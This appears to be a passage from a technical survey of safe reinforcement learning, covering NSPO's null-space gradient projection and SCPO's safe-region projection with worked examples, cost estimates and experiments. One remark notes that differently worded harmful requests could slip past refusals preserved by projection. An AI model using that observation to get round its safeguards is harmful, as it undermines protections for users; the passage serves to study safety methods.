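Safe LoRA and SaLoRA apply to fine-tuning in general. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projects gradients during reinforcement learning, but it does so to protect the model's general ability rather than its safety. Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other tasks, so the paper's algorithm, NSPO, removes the part of each safety update that would affect performance on those tasks.

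NSPO first records the inputs to a layer while the model works on general tasks. If k is one of these inputs, a weight change Δ alters the layer's output by Δk. The algorithm therefore projects the gradient onto the weight changes with Δk = 0 for every recorded k. For a layer with one output and the recorded input (1, 1), a gradient of (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), which is the same calculation as in the example of Rosen's method.

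Storing every recorded input would take too much memory, so NSPO uses the matrix KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the recorded inputs. For a layer with 4,096-dimensional inputs, KKᵀ has 16.8 million entries however many examples the algorithm records. With enough varied examples, no nonzero weight change satisfies the condition exactly. An implementation then has to ignore the directions in which the recorded inputs vary least, which makes the protection approximate.

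If every layer's update satisfies the condition exactly, the model's outputs on the recorded examples can't change, because each layer still receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs. This ties the constraint to behaviour more directly than a difference between two models does. One could reverse the roles by recording inputs from harmful requests that the model already refuses, then training it for some other reward. The projection would preserve those refusals, but a differently worded request could produce inputs the constraint doesn't cover.

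## Estimating the safe region from sampled weight updates, 2025 and 2026

Cao and Borrelli published SCPO in December 2025 and revised the paper with Joa in 2026. The method tests policies recently proposed during training and uses the results to estimate a small safe region around the current weights. It then projects each new update onto that region. By contrast, a stability certificate requires a model of the system, and a safety subspace requires two reference models.

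### A safe start and a measured constraint

SCPO starts from a certified backup controller plus a neural network that initially outputs zero, so the first policy behaves exactly like the backup controller. Training then changes only the network's weights θ.

Backpropagation gives the gradient of the training loss, and a step against it gives the raw update, Δ_raw. SCPO can measure the constraint function c(θ) but not its gradient a, so Cao and colleagues assume that c is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance in weight space. This curvature constant ℓ limits how far c can rise above its linear approximation:

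c(θ + Δ) ≤ c(θ) + aᵀΔ + ½ℓ‖Δ‖².

An update Δ is safe if the right-hand side is at most zero.

Earlier methods built safe regions in the same way. *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one variable, where the safe set runs from −1 to 1.5 and the current point is 1.49. A bound on the slope alone certifies only the points from 1.4836 to 1.4964. With a bound on curvature and an estimate of the slope, the certified region runs from 1.1502 to 1.4998, which is about 27 times as wide. But the method estimates the slope by finite differences, so every step needs an extra test for each variable.

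### The projection in all d dimensions

With the constraint gradient a, SCPO's projection would be to

minimise ‖Δ − Δ_raw‖² subject to c(θ) + aᵀΔ + ½ℓ‖Δ‖² ≤ 0.

Completing the square shows that the permitted updates form a ball with centre −a/ℓ and radius √(‖a‖² − 2ℓc(θ))/ℓ. Projecting an outside update onto this ball only requires shortening the vector from the centre to the update. For example, with c(θ) = −1, a = (2, 0) and ℓ = 1, the centre is (−2, 0) and the radius is √6, or about 2.45. A raw update of (1, 1) is about 3.16 from the centre, so the projection moves it to about (0.32, 0.77).

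This takes only a few operations per weight, even for a large network. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés use a formula of this kind for a limit on expected cost in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trace it to the Moving Balls Algorithm, an optimisation method from 2010, and estimate the gradients from rollouts of a stochastic policy. They tested it on a navigation task with five obstacles, using 800 weights for a point that can move in any direction and 8,000 for a robot that has to steer. The table shows averages over five runs.

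| Method | Return, point | Policies within the limit, point | Return, robot | Policies within the limit, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mestres and colleagues | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |

The version of CPO in this comparison used Euclidean distance instead of the Fisher matrix, which may have lowered its return.

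The difficulty with large networks is estimating a. The number of episodes needed to guarantee a safe update with a given probability grows slightly faster than d. For a 90% probability, going from 800 to 8,000 weights requires about 12 times as many episodes, if nothing else changes. The bound probably overestimates the number needed, since even 10 episodes per update kept violations under 0.4% in the point task.

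With several constraints, the safe region is the intersection of several balls. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) shows that the best update in this region is a combination of the reward gradient and the constraint gradients. With one constraint, the exact solution therefore lies in the plane that contains Δ_raw and a, however many weights the network has. A search limited to a small subspace can still find this solution if the subspace includes those two directions.

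### From d weights to m coefficients

SCPO doesn't have a, so it searches combinations of m recent updates:

Δ = ξ₁Δ₁ + … + ξ_mΔ_m.

The last of these, Δ_m, is the new raw update. The algorithm has tested the policy at the end of each stored update, so it has the values cᵢ = c(θ + Δᵢ).

The difference cᵢ − c(θ) estimates aᵀΔᵢ, the slope of the constraint along that update. Smoothness limits the error of this estimate to ½ℓ‖Δᵢ‖². Assuming the worst error for every update gives

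aᵀΔ ≤ Σᵢ ξᵢ(cᵢ − c(θ)) + ½ℓ Σᵢ |ξᵢ|‖Δᵢ‖².

Substituting this into the smoothness condition eliminates a:

(1 − Σᵢ ξᵢ)c(θ) + Σᵢ ξᵢcᵢ + ½ℓ(‖Σᵢ ξᵢΔᵢ‖² + Σᵢ |ξᵢ|‖Δᵢ‖²) ≤ 0.

SCPO finds the coefficients that satisfy this condition and bring the combined update closest to Δ_m. Each additional constraint adds a condition of the same form. The permitted coefficients form a convex set, and the objective is a convex quadratic, so a standard solver can find the best coefficients. The solver needs only the measured values, the curvature constants and the products ΔᵢᵀΔⱼ, which fill an m by m table.

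A line search may then shorten the update. Once the algorithm accepts a step, it subtracts that step from every stored update, so they all start from the new weights. When the memory is full, each new update replaces the oldest.

### One update worked by hand

Suppose the memory holds only the raw update, which has length 1. The current policy has c = −1, the policy after the full step has c = 0.5, and ℓ = 1. For a fraction ξ of the step, the condition is

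−(1 − ξ) + 0.5ξ + ½(ξ² + ξ) ≤ 0,

which simplifies to ξ² + 4ξ − 2 ≤ 0. The largest solution is √6 − 2, so SCPO accepts about 45% of the step. Without the curvature terms, the condition would be 1.5ξ ≤ 1, and the algorithm would accept 67%.

SCPO is more cautious than the two measurements require. The measured slope of 1.5 could be wrong by 0.5, so the condition uses a slope of 2. It also assumes that c curves upwards as strongly as ℓ allows. These assumptions contradict each other, because a function that started with a slope of 2 and curved upwards would rise by more than the measured 1.5. The fastest-rising function that passes through both measured points is −1 + 2ξ − ½ξ², which reaches zero at ξ = 0.59. The two measurements are therefore enough to show that 59% of the step is safe.

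A similar argument works for several updates when their coefficients are non-negative and add up to at most 1. It turns the plus sign in front of ‖Σᵢ ξᵢΔᵢ‖² into a minus sign, which permits longer steps. But the set of permitted coefficients may no longer be convex, which would make the projection harder to solve.

### Which directions the memory contains

If the memory has no useful direction besides the raw update, SCPO can only shorten that update. Suppose the policy has two weights, with c = −0.1, a = (1, 0) and no curvature. The raw update is (1, 1). Full projection gives (0.1, 1), which keeps all of the change in the second weight. If the memory holds only the raw update, SCPO gives (0.1, 0.1). If it also holds an earlier update of (−1, 0), SCPO can combine the two to get (0.1, 1).

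With two weights, any two directions that aren't parallel can be combined to produce a, but with a million weights and 16 stored updates, nothing ensures that any combination comes close to it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is conservative because projection creates no new directions for improvement. They plan to change the training objective to encourage safe exploration.

Curvature makes this harder at the edge of the safe set, where c = 0. There, a stored update of length s can help on its own only if it changes c by more than ½ℓs², the allowance for curvature. SCPO can follow the update if it lowers c by that much, or go the opposite way if it raises c. An update that runs along the boundary leaves c almost unchanged, so SCPO can't use it alone. Shorter updates are more useful because halving the length halves the change in c but quarters the allowance for curvature.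 Stored updates also become less useful as training moves away from the policies they lead to.

Research on training without constraints gives some support for using recent updates. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) examined two reinforcement learning algorithms on 12 simulated tasks. The gradients lay mostly in a small subspace where the training loss curves most strongly, and this subspace changed slowly during training. However, the experiments found the subspace by calculating curvature from a million samples, which is very different from storing 16 updates. They also measured gradients of the training loss, and SCPO always keeps the latest of these in its memory. The study did not measure the constraint gradient, which is the direction missing from that memory.

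Other methods choose directions at random. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) search along one line at a time. They tuned up to 40 settings of the Swiss Free Electron Laser while keeping electron losses below a limit. With 40 settings, a random line captures on average 2.5% of the gradient's squared length, far more than it would with a million weights.

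In *Random-Subspace Sequential Quadratic Programming for Constrained Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Zhang and Zardini (2026) choose a new random subspace at every update. They measure the objective and the constraints at two points along each direction, then solve a small quadratic program with linearised constraints. If that program has no acceptable solution, they draw another subspace. Unlike SCPO, the method doesn't keep every intermediate point safe.

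The method's convergence theorem requires a number of directions that depends mainly on the number of constraints. With one constraint, a million variables and moderate settings for the theorem's other quantities, it still requires about 5,500 directions, or 11,000 evaluations per update. In one test, the method solved a constrained problem with 100 variables, for which the theorem would require more than 500 directions. The theorem doesn't explain that success, because 100 variables allow only 100 independent directions. In another test, on a simulated power network, the basic method violated the constraints more than a version with a line search did.

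### How the computation grows with network size

Cao and colleagues contrast their small problem in m variables with CPO, whose update is defined over all d weights. Every step in filling in the solver's m by m table still depends on d, but solving the problem afterward does not. The following figures are for m = 16, with 4 bytes per number.

| | 1 million weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
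| Unknowns for the solver | 16 | 16 |
| Memory for the stored updates | 64 MB | 448 GB |
| Operations to form all the products ΔᵢᵀΔⱼ | 256 million | 1.8 trillion |
| Operations to choose one action | 2 million | 14 billion |

Computing the products takes m²d operations, and computing the training gradient on a batch of 50,000 states takes over a thousand times as much computation. An implementation can also reuse most of the table after each update and calculate only the products that involve the new update, which takes about 2md operations. Memory is a bigger obstacle for a model with 7 billion weights, because the stored updates take up 16 times as much space as the model. Training a low-rank adapter instead of the full model would shrink the stored updates.

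Rollouts take far more computation. A safety test that runs the policy for 200 steps from each of 2,500 starting states requires 500,000 actions. At a trillion operations per second, the network calculations take about one second for a network with a million weights and about two hours for one with 7 billion. SCPO needs at least two such tests per update, one for the raw policy and one for the projected policy, and another whenever a projected policy fails.

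SCPO saves time mainly by running fewer tests. If each test takes one second, SCPO's two tests take two seconds for a network with a million weights, while finite differences take nearly 12 days. SCPO is therefore practical for networks that are too large for finite differences, although its total computation still grows with d.

### Safety and improvement at each update

The safety guarantee works by induction. If the current policy is safe, setting every ξᵢ to zero satisfies the condition, so the projection always has a solution. Any solution is safe if ℓ is large enough. The permitted set is convex and includes the zero update, so a shortened step is also safe. The smoothness assumption only has to hold within a fixed distance of the current weights, because SCPO limits the raw update to that distance and the projection can't make it longer.

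The training loss also falls unless the projected update is zero. The angle at the projected point between the raw update and the zero update is at least 90 degrees, which implies

Δ_rawᵀΔ ≥ ‖Δ‖².

The raw update points directly down the slope of the loss, so the projected update has a downhill component too. A short enough step along the projected update must lower the loss on the current batch, and the line search finds such a step. But when each epoch draws a new batch, as in the paper's first experiment, the loss over all possible inputs can rise.

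In practice, ℓ is estimated from the stored tests, which give a lower bound on the curvature but can't rule out stronger curvature elsewhere. SCPO therefore tests each projected policy before accepting it. If the policy fails, the algorithm multiplies ℓ by a fixed factor and solves again. In the worked example, doubling ℓ lowers the accepted fraction from 45% to 35%, and doubling ℓ again lowers the fraction to 25%.

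Because of this final test, a poor estimate of ℓ can only cause extra attempts or unnecessarily short steps. It can't make SCPO accept a policy that fails on the test set. The practical guarantee therefore depends mostly on which scenarios the test set includes, and Cao and colleagues leave how to design it to future work. A policy may still be unsafe in a situation the set omits. The derivation also assumes exact measurements, so random variation between rollouts could make an unsafe policy pass.

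The guarantee covers only the policies that SCPO accepts. To measure c after the raw update, the algorithm has to run the uncorrected policy, which may be unsafe. Projected policies that fail the final test are also unsafe. This does no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot could have an accident during a test. Guo and colleagues avoid this by placing their test points close enough to the current point that the constraint can't reach its limit between them. Kirschner and colleagues also restrict the settings they test, which let them tune a working laser.

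### A regression test with a limited output

The first experiment is the regression problem described earlier. A network learns the function

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(7x),

which reaches about 1.95, well above the output limit of 1.4. The network begins with an output of zero everywhere, and each training epoch uses 64 inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

SCPO learned to follow f where it was within the limit and levelled off where f exceeded it, with no violations. For comparison, Cao and colleagues trained a network with a penalty for exceeding the limit, but the penalty did not strictly enforce it. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the penalty method had access to the gradient of the constraint. They showed the result for only one penalty weight, and a larger weight might have reduced the violations.

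The smoothness assumption fails at the start of this experiment because the constraint uses the absolute value of the output, which has a corner at zero, and the network's output starts there. The final test protects against any resulting error. Two separate constraints, one for the upper limit and one for the lower, would be smooth.

### Learning from a harmful expert

In the second experiment, the policy sets the acceleration of an object moving along a line to bring it to rest at zero. Position and velocity must both stay between −15 and 15, and acceleration between −1 and 1. The backup controller brings the object to rest with a standard linear rule, clipped to the acceleration limits.

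The policy learns to imitate an expert that Cao and colleagues deliberately made harmful. The expert's action is −2 times the sum of position and velocity, plus a perturbation, clipped to the same limit. Even without the perturbation, the expert can brake too late. For example, an object at position −15 with velocity 5.5 could stop near zero if it braked immediately, but the expert accelerates it until position and velocity add up to zero, when the velocity is about 6.8. Even at full braking, the object then travels beyond 16, past the position limit. The backup controller gives more weight to velocity, so it brakes earlier and stays inside the limit.

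The paper's first version used random noise as the perturbation. Imitation tends to average out such noise, which makes the expert less harmful to copy. The revised version gives each state its own fixed perturbation, which a network could learn.

The safety constraint requires a Lyapunov function V(x) to decrease by at least a required amount at each step under the learned policy. V(x) is the sum of ‖x‖² + u² over all future steps if the backup controller takes over in state x. In the first version of the paper, the required decrease was ‖x‖². The backup controller decreases V by ‖x‖² + u² at each step, which is u² more than required. This lets the learned policy differ from the backup controller, but only slightly near the target, where u is small.

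After 16 epochs, the learned policy had moved towards the expert's behaviour without becoming unstable. It still brought the object to the target from the states where the backup controller could, while the expert failed in a substantial part of that region. The experiment is a useful test of whether projection can reject bad updates, since the training signal pushed the policy towards unsafe behaviour. It doesn't compare SCPO with another safe learning algorithm, so it doesn't show whether SCPO learns faster or more safely than CPO or a Lagrangian method.

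The first version checked safety on a grid of 50 positions by 50 velocities. Neighbouring grid points are about 0.6 apart, while the target region has a radius of 0.01. Such grids are impractical for robots with many state variables, so a larger test would need another way to choose scenarios. Cao and colleagues tested nothing larger than this two-variable system, and neither experiment used a physical robot or a large network.
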